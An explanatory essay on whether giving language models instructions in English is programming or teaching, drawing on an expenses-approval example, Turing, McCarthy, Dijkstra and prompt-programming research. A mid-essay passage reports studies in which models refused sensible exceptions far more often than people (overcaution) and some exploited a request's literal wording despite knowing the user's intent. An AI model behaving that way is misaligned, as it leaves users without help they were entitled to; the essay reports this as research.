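# Does teaching a machine in natural language count as programming it, and what follows for judging its generality?

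## What it means to tell a machine what to do

A language model is a computer system that continues text. Its makers build it by fitting it to a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products built this way. Anyone who can write a sentence can give such a system a task its makers never listed, such as sorting complaints by department or rewriting minutes as a ship's log.

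People disagree about whether this makes the systems general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. People learn to do much of their work by being told how, so a machine that takes instruction as a new employee does seems to have some of the employee's breadth. A sceptic can reply that every computer does what its instructions make it do, that English is just a more comfortable language for writing them, and that nobody has ever considered computers intelligent because of their breadth. The disagreement depends on what it means to tell a machine what to do, which a small office task illustrates.

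### One rule at an expenses desk

Suppose a firm has this rule for staff expenses: approve claims under 50 euros with a receipt; send the rest to Maria. Maria is the finance manager. Four different systems could take over handling the claims.

A programmer could write the rule as code:

```
if amount < 50 and has_receipt:
    approve(claim)
else:
    forward(claim, "Maria")
```

These lines are a program, a set of instructions that a machine carries out. They are also an example of hard-coding, which means writing the solution to a task into a system's code in advance. The programmer did all the thinking about expenses, and the machine compares a number with 50 and checks a box.

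A firm that had lost the rule but kept its files could instead use a classifier, a system that sorts new cases on the pattern of old ones. Suppose each claim is given as two numbers, the amount *a* in euros and *r*, which is 1 if there is a receipt and 0 if not. The classifier computes a score, *s* = *w*₁*r* − *w*₂*a*, and turns it into a probability of approval, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are its weights, the stored parameters that determine what it does with an input. Training means adjusting the weights using data. The training software starts from arbitrary values, compares the output for each old claim with the desk's decision, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. If it stops at *w*₁ = 20 and *w*₂ = 0.4, a claim with a receipt scores above zero exactly when it is under 50 euros, and a claim without one never does. The classifier then applies the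 rule, although nobody wrote the rule into it and the figure 50 appears nowhere in its code.

A language model can handle a claim without the code or the files. Somebody types the rule in English and adds the details of the claim, and the model continues the text with "approve" or "send to Maria". The typed text is called the prompt. In-context learning is researchers' term for a model doing a new task based on instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Both stating the rule and pasting in twenty old decisions would count.

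The fourth system is a new clerk who hears the same English sentence on her first morning. All four systems approve a 45-euro taxi fare with a receipt, so we can't distinguish them by how they handle ordinary claims.

### How a prompt works while the weights stay fixed

The term "in-context learning" can mislead, because using a large language model normally leaves its billions of weights unchanged. The prompt enters as data. Software cuts it into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer of the model recomputes these lists, mixing into each one numbers from the tokens before it. The weights fix the procedure for working out how much each earlier token contributes, using values supplied by the prompt. The last layer's numbers yield a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to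 the text and runs the calculation again. Changing "50" to "80" in the expenses rule can therefore change the decision on a 60-euro claim without changing the weights. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the bare model "stateless". A new conversation begins with the same weights but without the expenses rule, so a person or another piece of software has to supply it again.

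### Two receipts for one headset

Now an employee buys a headset for 60 euros, has the shop make out two receipts for 30, and hands in two claims. Each claim satisfies the rule as written. The US Army's purchasing rules on *Split Purchases* forbid holders of government purchase cards from deliberately breaking up a known requirement in this way to stay under a limit. The ban applies only to known requirements. A cardholder who receives a request for 6,000 dollars of goods on Monday and another from the same customer for 5,000 dollars on Wednesday may place both orders, because on Monday he did not know the second request was coming.

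The code will approve both claims for the split headset purchase until a programmer thinks of splitting and adds a rule against it, perhaps one that sums all claims by the same person at the same shop on the same day. That rule would miss an employee who waits until the next day, and it would catch one who honestly went back for a second item, because the form doesn't record what the buyer knew.

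The classifier does no better. It gives each half of the split claim a score of 8, which means a 99.97% probability of approval, whereas a single claim for 60 euros would have got 1.8%. Training it on more old claims would not help as long as it receives each claim separately, as only two numbers. An engineer would have to add an input, such as the claimant's total for the week, and find past claims that somebody had labelled as split.

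The clerk might also miss the trick on a busy day. But she can notice that the receipts have consecutive numbers, guess what the 50-euro limit is for, and ask the employee about it or take both receipts to Maria, even though the rule as she heard it doesn't require her to take either one. She is also likely to recognize the trick next month, having seen it once.

The language model can detect a split claim only if its prompt contains information about both halves. If the firm's software submits each claim in a fresh prompt, the model has no sign of the first half when it processes the second, so it can't detect the split however well it reads rules. What goes into each prompt is determined by the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools, prompts and repeated attempts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the harness as a system for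 managing context, which aims to give the model everything useful for the task at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A harness that looks up the claimant's recent claims and adds them to the prompt does part of the detecting, and an engineer had to decide that it should. It is then unclear how much credit the model deserves for detecting the split.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports a trial similar to the expenses desk, in which a language model checked 11 loan applications against 36 written rules, making 396 checks. People had already identified 13 policy exceptions in the files, and the model marked 11 of them correctly. In one of the two misses, it recognised the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application had already disclosed it. The model also found exceptions that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral,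 and raised some false alarms. Two checks came back as needing manual review, the equivalent of being sent to Maria. Thirteen exceptions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the trial shows a model applying written rules to files and sometimes finding exceptions that people had overlooked.

### The laptop and the clerk

The sceptic's comparison with ordinary computers rests on the mathematical idea of a universal machine, which dates from 1936. Such a machine can imitate any other computing machine once it has that machine's description. The British mathematician Alan Turing devised it for a proof that some problems cannot be solved by any computing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a universal machine whose tape has two regions. One holds the rules of the machine to be imitated, written as a string of letters, and the other holds a running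 record of that machine's states. The universal machine reads the latest state, finds the matching rule, marks what that rule prescribes, writes out the next state and repeats the cycle. Both the rules and the results are letters on the tape that the machine can compare, copy and erase. The same machine can therefore do a different job when it is given different rules, without any change to its construction.

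A laptop is a universal machine in this sense, apart from its limited memory. With the right program, it can do almost any computable task, including running the expenses code, processing payroll and playing chess. Yet nobody calls a laptop generally intelligent. For each task, a programmer worked out what to do and wrote it down.

A language model with a prompt looks similar to a universal machine with a program. The model's weights stay fixed, as the universal machine's construction does, and a string of symbols supplied from outside determines which task gets done. Researchers have since proved theorems about how far the likeness goes. The usual definitions of a program don't exclude English either. The US copyright statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes in *Computer Program that may include a videogame*, covers any statements or instructions for use "directly or indirectly in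 a computer in order to bring about a certain result" and names no programming language. Brazil's software law, the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 9.609, de 19 de fevereiro de 1998* (1998), explicitly includes instructions "in natural or coded language". Legislators wrote these definitions to settle who owns a text, so they are weak evidence about the nature of intelligence, but they show that the word "program" has a broad meaning.

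Programming in this broad sense would include instructing the clerk as well. The National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works, a US commission on copyright, observed in its *Final Report* that a person can read, understand and follow the instructions in a program. Given the four lines of code and a brief explanation, the clerk could run the desk from them. If a set of instructions that somebody carries out were enough for programming, then training staff would be programming too, and the comparison with the laptop would no longer count against language models in particular.

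If instructing a language model is programming, the model's range may be like a laptop's, which is wide because its users are resourceful. If instructing it is more like teaching a clerk on the first morning, its range may be like the clerk's, and would then bear on whether the model is generally intelligent. Neither conclusion is certain. A machine that accepts programs in loose English and fills the gaps sensibly could have abilities no laptop has, whether or not we call the English programming, and a pupil can be teachable within a narrow field but hopeless outside it.

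### Goal, method, answer

So far "telling" has covered very different amounts of help, so it is useful to grade instructions by how much of the solution they supply. Maria could give the clerk the answer by telling her to approve three particular claims and bring back the other two. She could give the clerk a method, such as the 50-euro rule. Or she could give her only the goal, for example that small expenses should go through without fuss but nobody should spend a larger sum unless a manager has looked at it.

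The verdict on the dilemma may well differ by grade. Someone given the answer only has to copy it, and successful copying is no evidence of a machine's generality. Given the method, the clerk must still decide whether a photograph of a till slip is a receipt and whether two slips for one headset are one claim or two. A laptop can apply the method only after a programmer has turned words like "receipt" and "claim" into fields on a form. Given only the goal, the clerk has to devise the method herself, but she can deal with odd cases more easily. The goal settles the split claims at once, because 60 euros were about to leave the firm without a manager checking them. Typing the same goal into a laptop without a language model does nothing. One could therefore hold that supplying answers is programming and supplying goals is not, and still disagree about whether supplying methods is.

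Experiments give some reason to think that what an instruction includes affects how language models act on it. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 a series of simple policies, along with cases that breached them. In one case, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked you not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Among the people, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models nearly always declined. Across sixty combinations of policy and breach, most models refused far more often than people did. The prompts quoted in the paper give the limit without the reason for it, so people had to supply the reason themselves, and evidently did.

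In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) used stories that state the reason for a rule. In one, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets will not disturb the customers, and the reader judges whether visitors such as a blind man with a quiet guide dog and a woman with a squawking parrot broke the rule. Every tested model's judgements depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording, and for four of the models this held in stories written after their training data ended. The parrot case is the closest to the split claims, since the woman follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Judgements on such cases were far from unanimous. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the rule broken a little under half the time, and Claude 3 Opus about a fifth of the time.

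Together, the two studies do not quite show that models handle exceptions once they know what a rule is for. One tested what the model would do, the other tested how it judged whether somebody had broken a rule, and neither compared the same cases with and without the purpose. A model may also know what an instructor wants and still not act on it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), all but the smallest models correctly reported that a user who asks for "some" of a thing means more than one, but a few of the stronger ones, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, still handed over a single item.

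Training can also supply what the prompt leaves out. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on fifty human decisions and the reasons people gave for them, the average gap between its refusal rate and the human rate fell from 42.6 percentage points to 15.9. Versions trained on a single scenario also came closer to human refusal rates on other scenarios, with an average gap of 23.6 points. A user who gave the trained model the same 10-dollar limit alone would get more sensible behaviour.

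This makes it harder to infer how general a person or machine is from the grade of the instruction they follow. The grade measures what the instructor supplied, but not where the rest came from. A button marked "process expenses" conveys only a goal, and it works because a programmer hard-coded the method. A language model that does well with only a goal may have worked out a method, or it may be reproducing one of the many expenses policies in its training text. The clerk also draws on what she learned at school and perhaps in a previous job.

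## Turing and McCarthy on programming, teaching and credit

Turing compared programming with teaching several times between 1947 and 1951, when he was working on some of the first electronic computers. He thought that a machine could be programmed by teaching it, and that schooling people was something like programming machines. He then had to work out what a machine or a person needs besides obedience.

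### A person with a rule book

In the 1940s a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called a man together with the written rules he carries out a "paper machine". A man with paper, a pencil and an eraser, held to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, because he will do a different job when he gets different rules. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes the same worker as having a book of rules and no authority to depart from it in any detail. An instructed person can thus literally be a programmed machine. If the clerk at the expenses desk followed the 50-euro rule this strictly, she would approve both halves of the split headset claim, as the four lines of code do.

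Turing called the rule book a convenient fiction, since real human computers remember what they have to do. In this respect, a language model with the rule in its prompt is closer to the paper machine than to a human computer.

In the 1948 report, Turing also distinguishes two ways of changing a machine's behaviour from outside, which he called interference. In "screwdriver interference", somebody removes parts of the machine and puts in others. In "paper interference", somebody only communicates information to the machine, which then behaves differently. With a universal machine, screwdriver interference is no more powerful than paper interference, because a new description on the tape can do the same job as new parts. By this definition, typing the expenses rule into a language model is paper interference, and so is saying it to the clerk. Training a model is harder to classify, because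 nobody replaces a component but the procedure that reads the prompt changes.

Turing also applied the term "paper interference" to people. He wrote that a university graduate has had twenty years or more of contact with other human beings, including teachers who deliberately tried to modify his behaviour, and that this contact leaves him with a large stock of standard routines. The term therefore covers both schooling and programming and does not distinguish between them.

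Turing did not think that obedience amounted to intelligence. Proudfoot's *Child machines* quotes his description of turning a brain or a machine into a universal machine as "the extremest form of discipline", along with his next point, that intelligence also requires initiative. He remarked that an adult who merely obeyed orders given in a language would resemble a universal machine and would have no common sense. So he would have agreed with the sceptic about laptops, since he thought that being able to carry out any procedure somebody spells out was not enough for intelligence.

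Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, had already warned the London Mathematical Society that the machine takes everything literally, "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", so the person giving it orders has to say exactly what they mean. He thought people could address it in any language, provided that the language was exact, which English is not, and that the machine had instructions for interpreting it.

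### Why a pupil needs orders

By 1950 Turing was writing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people working for fifty years might program a computer to pass for a human in conversation, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be fairly easy to write and most of the work would be in the teaching.

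The obvious way to teach such a "child machine" is by reward and punishment. The machine is built so that it becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. Turing noted that this doesn't require the machine to have feelings. He tried the method on a machine with an incomplete program. As Proudfoot describes, a "pain" signal cancelled a tentative line of the program and a "pleasure" signal made it permanent. Turing found the results disappointing because the machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

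Turing gave a general reason to expect this in his 1950 paper. If a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments given. Turing's example was a child who would be very sore after learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

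Maria can say the expenses rule in five seconds, but a pupil working it out one character at a time could need hundreds of yes-or-no answers. The rule has 68 characters, counting spaces. If each could be any of 64 symbols, the pupil would need six answers per character, since each well-chosen question halves the possibilities and 2⁶ = 64. The whole rule would take 6 × 68 = 408 answers. A pupil who knew English would need far fewer, because he could guess many of the letters from the ones before, but he would be relying on a language he had already learned.

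Turing concluded that the teacher needs other, "unemotional" channels for sending orders in some language. She can still use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey these orders. Once it does, she needs far fewer rewards and punishments.

He also sketched how an order might take effect in a child machine with a built-in system of logic. Its store holds propositions of different standing, such as conjectures, proved theorems and statements by an authority. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the following happens:

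1. The machine adds "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" to its well-established facts.
2. It already has another such fact, "Everything that teacher says is true."
3. From these two it infers "Do your homework now", which becomes well established too.
4. The machine's construction makes it carry out an imperative as soon as it classes that imperative as well established, so the homework gets started.

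A logician may object that an order can't be true. Turing was content with inferences that would not satisfy the most exacting logicians.

Turing described the control unit of an ordinary computer as constructed so that it necessarily obeys the instructions in the right order. The child machine's obedience depends on a belief about the teacher, because it treats what she says first of all as evidence. If the second fact were "Teacher is sometimes joking", the machine could record her words and do nothing. Other knowledge can also come between the order and the act, as when the clerk takes two receipts to Maria although the rule is to approve them. Still, the fourth step is as automatic as anything in a laptop. Turing's pupil is entirely a program, and he evidently saw no conflict between being a program and being taught.

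Some orders would concern the machine's choice of method. A logical system permits a great many next steps, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The teacher might therefore tell the machine not to use a method once it knows a quicker one. Turing expected an authority to supply some of these orders and the machine to produce others by generalising from experience.

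### The advice taker

The American computer scientist John McCarthy designed a similar machine for a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. The machine, which he called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958), existed only on paper. The program would store sentences in a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and act when a conclusion was an imperative. Its users would improve its behaviour just by making statements to it.

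McCarthy ultimately wanted a machine that learns from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it alone. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position. The program could improve in ways Samuel had anticipated, but it could not discover an abstract principle of play such as "the opposition". McCarthy knew of no way to express such abstractions except in language.

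McCarthy observed that people program a computer mainly with a sequence of imperatives, but instruct each other mainly in declarative sentences that describe the situation, adding a few imperatives to say what they want. Imperatives run faster because the procedure is already laid out, and they require no previous knowledge from the machine. Declaratives let the hearer use what she already knows and draw consequences from it. Their order matters less, which makes afterthoughts easier to add, and the speaker needs to know less about the hearer's present state. If Maria mentions that one shop will split a receipt on request, the clerk can work out what to look for, whereas a programmer given the same information has to find where it belongs in the code.

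But grammar is only a rough guide. The expenses rule consists of two imperatives, and Maria would phrase it the same way for a human clerk, who can follow it because she knows what receipts and claims are. The advantages McCarthy describes come from what the hearer already knows, and an imperative can draw on that knowledge as well as a declarative can.

McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. The user is at a desk at home, the car is at home too, and the user wants to be at the airport. The program also has the premises that one can walk around a home and drive around a county, and that both the home and the airport are in the county. It deduces that walking would bring the user to the car and that driving would then bring him to the airport. It concludes with an imperative to walk from the desk to the car, and this conclusion starts the action, as the fourth step does in Turing's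 homework example.

McCarthy set a condition for claiming that the user has supplied only a goal. Apart from the goal and the user's present position, every premise had to be something that a machine as good as a person at finding its way around would already have in memory. No premise could anticipate this particular problem, or a class of problems narrower than those any human can be expected to have solved before. The condition gives a way to check whether a machine that seems to need only a goal has had the method hard-coded.

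### Bar-Hillel's objections

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He first objected to the program's inference that if the user is at the desk and the desk is at home, then the user is at home. If "at" means "right next to", this pattern of inference fails, because repeating it would put everything right next to everything else. He also denied that the program's conclusion followed from its premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or the user could cancel the flight, and the premises did not include when the plane left, how far away the airport was or how fast the car could go. He thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

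Bar-Hillel's deeper objection concerned relevance. A machine with countless millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few it needs as premises. People often fail at this, and he doubted that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

McCarthy replied that his "at" stood for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, which settles the first complaint. He had meant the example to show kinds of reasoning, not as a practical travel problem. He intended the logic to be faultless, but said nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. But unlike Bar-Hillel, he thought the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the small example, and that once he had solved them there, enlarging the model would be easy. Oliver Selfridge, another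 participant, thought the real test was whether McCarthy could make small changes to the program until it worked, and said nobody knew that yet.

Bar-Hillel had the stronger argument about relevance. McCarthy specified how to tell the advice taker things and how it would draw conclusions, but he left the details of how it would choose premises for another paper. He himself wrote that any intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures for making that choice. His paper gives only a tentative scheme, in which the program looks first at facts filed under the exact goal, then at facts about wanting to be somewhere, then at facts about wanting anything at all.

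Handling the split claim takes the same ability. Nobody tells the clerk that receipt numbers matter, and on most days they don't. She has seen thousands of numbers on slips of paper, and she recalls the right two when she needs them. A machine that stores everything it is told could still fail to do this.

### What the instructor needs to know

McCarthy wanted people to be able to tell the advice taker how to improve with no more knowledge of its internal structure than they need to instruct a human being. Turing had made a similar point eight years earlier, writing that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, though she may be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted her with someone programming a computation, who wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment and gets it only with a struggle.

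These remarks suggest that instructing a machine is programming if the instructor has to keep track of the machine's internal workings, and teaching if she doesn't. In a talk of about 1951, Turing described an arrangement that would enforce this distinction. A competent schoolmaster educates the machine but is not allowed any detailed knowledge of how it works. The mechanic who built it may keep it running, and if he suspects a fault he may return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but he may not teach. Without this separation, somebody who knew the mechanism could choose lessons that automatically built it up into a form he had planned beforehand, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He did not propose to use the arrangement in early experiments, since it would test only the mechanic's honesty.

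The engineers of some later robots were in something like the schoolmaster's position. Proudfoot's example is Cog, a robot with a head, torso and arms from Rodney Brooks's project in the 1990s. Many people helped to train Cog to reach for objects and play with toys, and its engineers often no longer knew exactly what was going on inside it. A person who types the expenses rule into a language model knows no more about the model's weights than those engineers knew about Cog's inner workings, and to that extent is teaching the model, whether or not the prompt is also a program.

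But a teacher's ignorance of the mechanism can't be enough to make something teaching. Someone who sets a washing machine to 40 degrees knows nothing about its circuits, and nobody would call that teaching. The manufacturer's engineers knew the circuits and had already decided what the dial would do. Turing's arrangement excludes this case because the teacher doesn't know the mechanism and the person who does isn't allowed to supply the lesson. Ignorance may not be necessary either. If brain science let a teacher watch her pupil's neurons as he learned to divide, she would still be teaching him, unless she used her knowledge to put the skill directly into his brain. Turing's real worry seems to have been that somebody would use inside knowledge to do the pupil's learning for him.

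### When the teacher taught the method

The oldest argument against crediting machines for what they do comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If so, any intelligence in what it did would belong to the people who gave the orders.

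In 1948 Turing argued that if a machine's intelligence were only its maker's, a teacher would likewise deserve the credit for a pupil's discoveries. But a teacher who is pleased that her methods worked still does not claim the pupil's results unless she communicated them to him. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing granted that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but denied that we must therefore know what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

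This settles the easy cases. When Maria tells the clerk which three claims to approve, she has communicated the result and may claim it. When she gives only the goal and the clerk devises a method, the clerk gets the credit. Cases where the teacher supplied the method are harder. Suppose a child who has learned long division at school works out that 4,836 divided by 12 is 403. His teacher never told him that number, so by Turing's rule she can't claim it. Yet the child hasn't discovered much, and a pocket calculator gives the same quotient, though its engineers never stored it there. So a machine doesn't deserve credit for a result merely because nobody communicated it.

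Turing might have accepted part of this. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, and he blamed this fallacy for the belief that there is no virtue in merely working consequences out. The child did do the division. How much credit a pupil earns for such work plausibly depends on how much the method left him to decide. Long division leaves no choices, but proof by induction leaves many, since the student often has to find the right statement before showing that it holds for one number and passes from each number to the next. The expenses rule leaves the clerk almost nothing to decide about the taxi fare and a good deal about the split headset.

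This fits the description in Turing's 1948 report of the graduate who, once his teachers have given him his routines, can try new combinations of them, vary them slightly and apply them in new ways. It also fits the 1947 lecture, where Turing imagined a machine that altered its own instructions beyond recognition and still produced worthwhile results. He compared it to a pupil who learns his master's lessons and then goes well beyond them "by his own work", and said that one would be obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

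Applying this standard requires knowing what the machine had already learned. A combination of routines that looks new may have been taught in full in an earlier lesson, and disputes over what current models have achieved are often about whether this happened.

### People are taught too

In the 1947 lecture Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He thought the long training that mathematicians always undergo was not unlike putting instruction tables into a machine, so we should not expect a machine to build up many tables on its own. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge," he said, and he saw no reason to demand more of a machine. In 1950 he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. Proudfoot uses this point against sceptics who dismiss whatever an educated machine does as the result of earlier programming. Proudfoot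 argues that a mathematician's training is also akin to programming, yet nobody concludes that mathematicians can't do anything new.

Suppose that an ability doesn't count towards a machine's generality if the machine has it only because somebody taught it. By the same rule, the clerk's work at the expenses desk wouldn't count towards her generality, nor would her reading or arithmetic, and she would have hardly any generality left. We do count these abilities in people, so teaching is no reason to disqualify a machine's abilities.

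I find no good answer to that as far as it goes, but it doesn't go very far.

The comparison between training a mathematician and programming removes one reason for discounting a taught ability, without giving any reason to count it. If the two are alike, the laptop's ability to run payroll isn't disqualified merely because a programmer supplied it, so the laptop must fall short for some other reason.

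The usual reply is that people also show initiative. They invent methods, notice when a rule has stopped serving its purpose, and resist ridiculous orders. Turing would have agreed, since he said that discipline was not enough. How much initiative to require is still an open question. Most mathematicians would fail a test that required them to invent all their methods from nothing. The clerk shows a more ordinary amount of initiative when she connects two receipts and asks Maria about them, and that seems a fairer standard for a machine meant to do her job.

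Initiative also leads to mistakes. Turing complained that we overlook a mathematician's mistakes when he tries out a new technique and give him another chance, but would probably show a machine no mercy. He argued that if we expect a machine to be infallible, we can't also expect it to be intelligent. In 1950 he described intelligent behaviour as a slight departure from the complete discipline of computation, but not one that leads to random behaviour or pointless loops. A clerk who uses her judgement will occasionally send Maria a perfectly good claim, so doing the same doesn't show that a model lacks judgement.

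Fair play may also work against the machine. Turing thought it unfair to compare a machine straight from the factory with a university graduate who had been learning for twenty years. But a language model has already been trained on far more text than the expenses clerk could read in a lifetime, so a fair test of its initiative would need a trick new to both.

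## Is a prompt a program? Arguments on both sides

Turing's phrase "paper interference" covers both programming a machine and schooling a person, so it doesn't settle whether the expenses rule becomes a program when somebody types it into a language model. Philosophers of computer science have proposed definitions of "program" that might settle the question. The broadest definitions include prompts, but the stricter ones require a precision that English rarely has.

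### Definitions broad enough for a prompt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* paraphrases the philosopher James Moor's 1978 description of a computer program as a set of instructions that a computer may execute. The typed expenses rule fits this description because it consists of two instructions that a computer holds in memory, and changing them changes how the computer behaves. Moor also thought that the line between software and hardware depends on a person's job, so a circuit engineer may call something software that a programmer calls hardware. By the same reasoning, a model's weights can be software to the people who train them and part of the machine to someone typing a prompt.

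Peter Suber went further in 1988, counting as software any pattern that a machine could read and execute. He argued that every definite structure qualifies, because one can always invent a syntax and a semantics that turn it into instructions. On this view, both the taxi receipt and the rule for handling it are programs, and we learn almost nothing about a prompt by calling it a program. William Duncan's narrower 2017 definition requires the instructions to be in a programming language, which excludes the expenses rule unless English is one.

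Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the hottest new programming language is English. Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) summarises a 2025 talk in which he called language models a new kind of computer that people program in English. In *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that almost four million people had viewed the 2023 remark. Marcus agreed that programming in English was an old dream but doubted that it would work as well as promised. Karpathy's slogan leaves open what English would have to do to count as a programming language.

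### The prompt as a function call

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had already developed the comparison in more detail. They described writing prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3 as "programming in natural language" and argued that a prompt often works like a function call. A programmer who wants the month's claims in order of size writes `sort`, and the computer runs a procedure that somebody else wrote. Similarly, the prompt "translate French to English" picks out something the model learned to do in training, without explaining how to do it.

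They tested this on French sentences, scoring the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On Curie, one of the GPT-3 models, OpenAI's original prompt format with ten worked examples scored 27.9. A bare prompt with no examples, just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. On the smaller Babbage model, the bare prompt scored slightly lower than the ten-example prompt, 23.5 against 25.1. One task on two old models can't show that prompts never teach a model anything. But ten sentences are too few to learn French from, so the model must have relied mostly on what it had learned in training.

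This argument supports the sceptic less than its programming vocabulary suggests. If Reynolds and McDonell are right, the person who types the prompt is programming but contributes very little of the program. In ordinary software, the rest is in a library that a programmer wrote for the purpose, whereas nobody wrote GPT-3 a procedure for translating. Maria likewise calls on an existing ability when she asks a clerk who reads French to translate a French invoice. Reynolds and McDonell even advise the prompt writer to work out how a human author would continue the text, and they compare prompt writing to the art of persuasion.

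Prompts can also be classified by where they fit in the making of software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stack of levels, using the example of an app that blocks nuisance calls. The intention is the customer's wish to be rid of the calls. The specification is to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, and refuse any call from a number on it. This specification can be written in ordinary English and still be complete. Normally a programmer then devises an algorithm and writes code, and a compiler translates the code into operations a processor can perform.

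A user of a language model types a specification and gets the result, without anyone writing the levels in between. Adorni and Grosso (2026), in *Natural Language Programming*, therefore call prompts "executable specifications". They add that a prompt often expresses a partly specified intention, which the user and the model refine in conversation. In conventional programming, a programmer may also revise her code at length, but the computer does not help decide what she meant by it.

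### Dijkstra's objection

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the whole idea of programming in natural language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). Its supporters assumed that people would have less to do if the machine did more of the work of understanding. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is also work, and changing the interface can add work for both the person and the machine.

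Dijkstra thought programming in English would add a great deal of work. A formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He cited the history of mathematics as evidence. He claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that the symbols of Descartes, Leibniz and others later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. If computers had accepted only native languages from the start, he guessed, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way back to a formal system, which might have taken a few thousand years.

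Dijkstra wrote of machines "to be programmed in our native tongues" and predicted that they would be as hard to make as to use. He thought English was a bad way to program a machine but didn't deny that using it would be programming, so his argument can't by itself support the view that prompts aren't programs.

His prediction has partly come true. The machines exist, and people with no training use them, but engineers who want dependable results have been putting formal structure back. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) presents LMQL, a language that mixes English prompts with variables, loops and limits on the model's output. One example prompt has a model name an expert on the circumference of the earth and then give the answer that expert would give. The older model GPT-2 completed the first part with "a physicist", but also with a rambling sentence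 about geophysics textbooks and with "actually Mother Earth herself?". An LMQL program can limit the name to three words and stop at the first full stop.

LMQL enforces such limits with a mask, a list with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for every other. Suppose a model handling an expense claim may answer only "approve" or "Maria". It gives "approve" a probability of 0.5 and "Maria" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over other words. The mask sets the probabilities of those other words to zero, and dividing by 0.8 raises the remaining two to 0.625 and 0.375. The firm's payment software will always get a word it can process, though it may be the wrong one. Much of the programming in "Prompting Is Programming", the paper that introduced LMQL, therefore consists of adding formal rules that English lacks, which is roughly what Dijkstra expected people to do.

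A program in formal notation can also be unambiguous and still give the wrong answer. If an employee enters a London taxi fare of 45 pounds as 45, the code compares it with 50 and approves it, although at 1.15 euros to the pound the fare is 51.75 euros, which is over the limit. A clerk who sees the pound sign on the receipt may well catch the error, and so may a language model if the receipt is in its prompt.

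### Ambiguity and the knowledge of the reader

Several classic definitions of an algorithm would exclude the expenses rule because it is vague. Donald Knuth required every step to be rigorous and unambiguous for each case, and the mathematician A. A. Markov allowed no arbitrary choices during execution. Robin Hill denies that recipes are algorithms, on the grounds that they aren't effective, which is plausible given steps like "season to taste". If a program has to express an algorithm that meets these standards, "with a receipt" is enough to disqualify the prompt, because it is unclear whether a photograph of a receipt counts.

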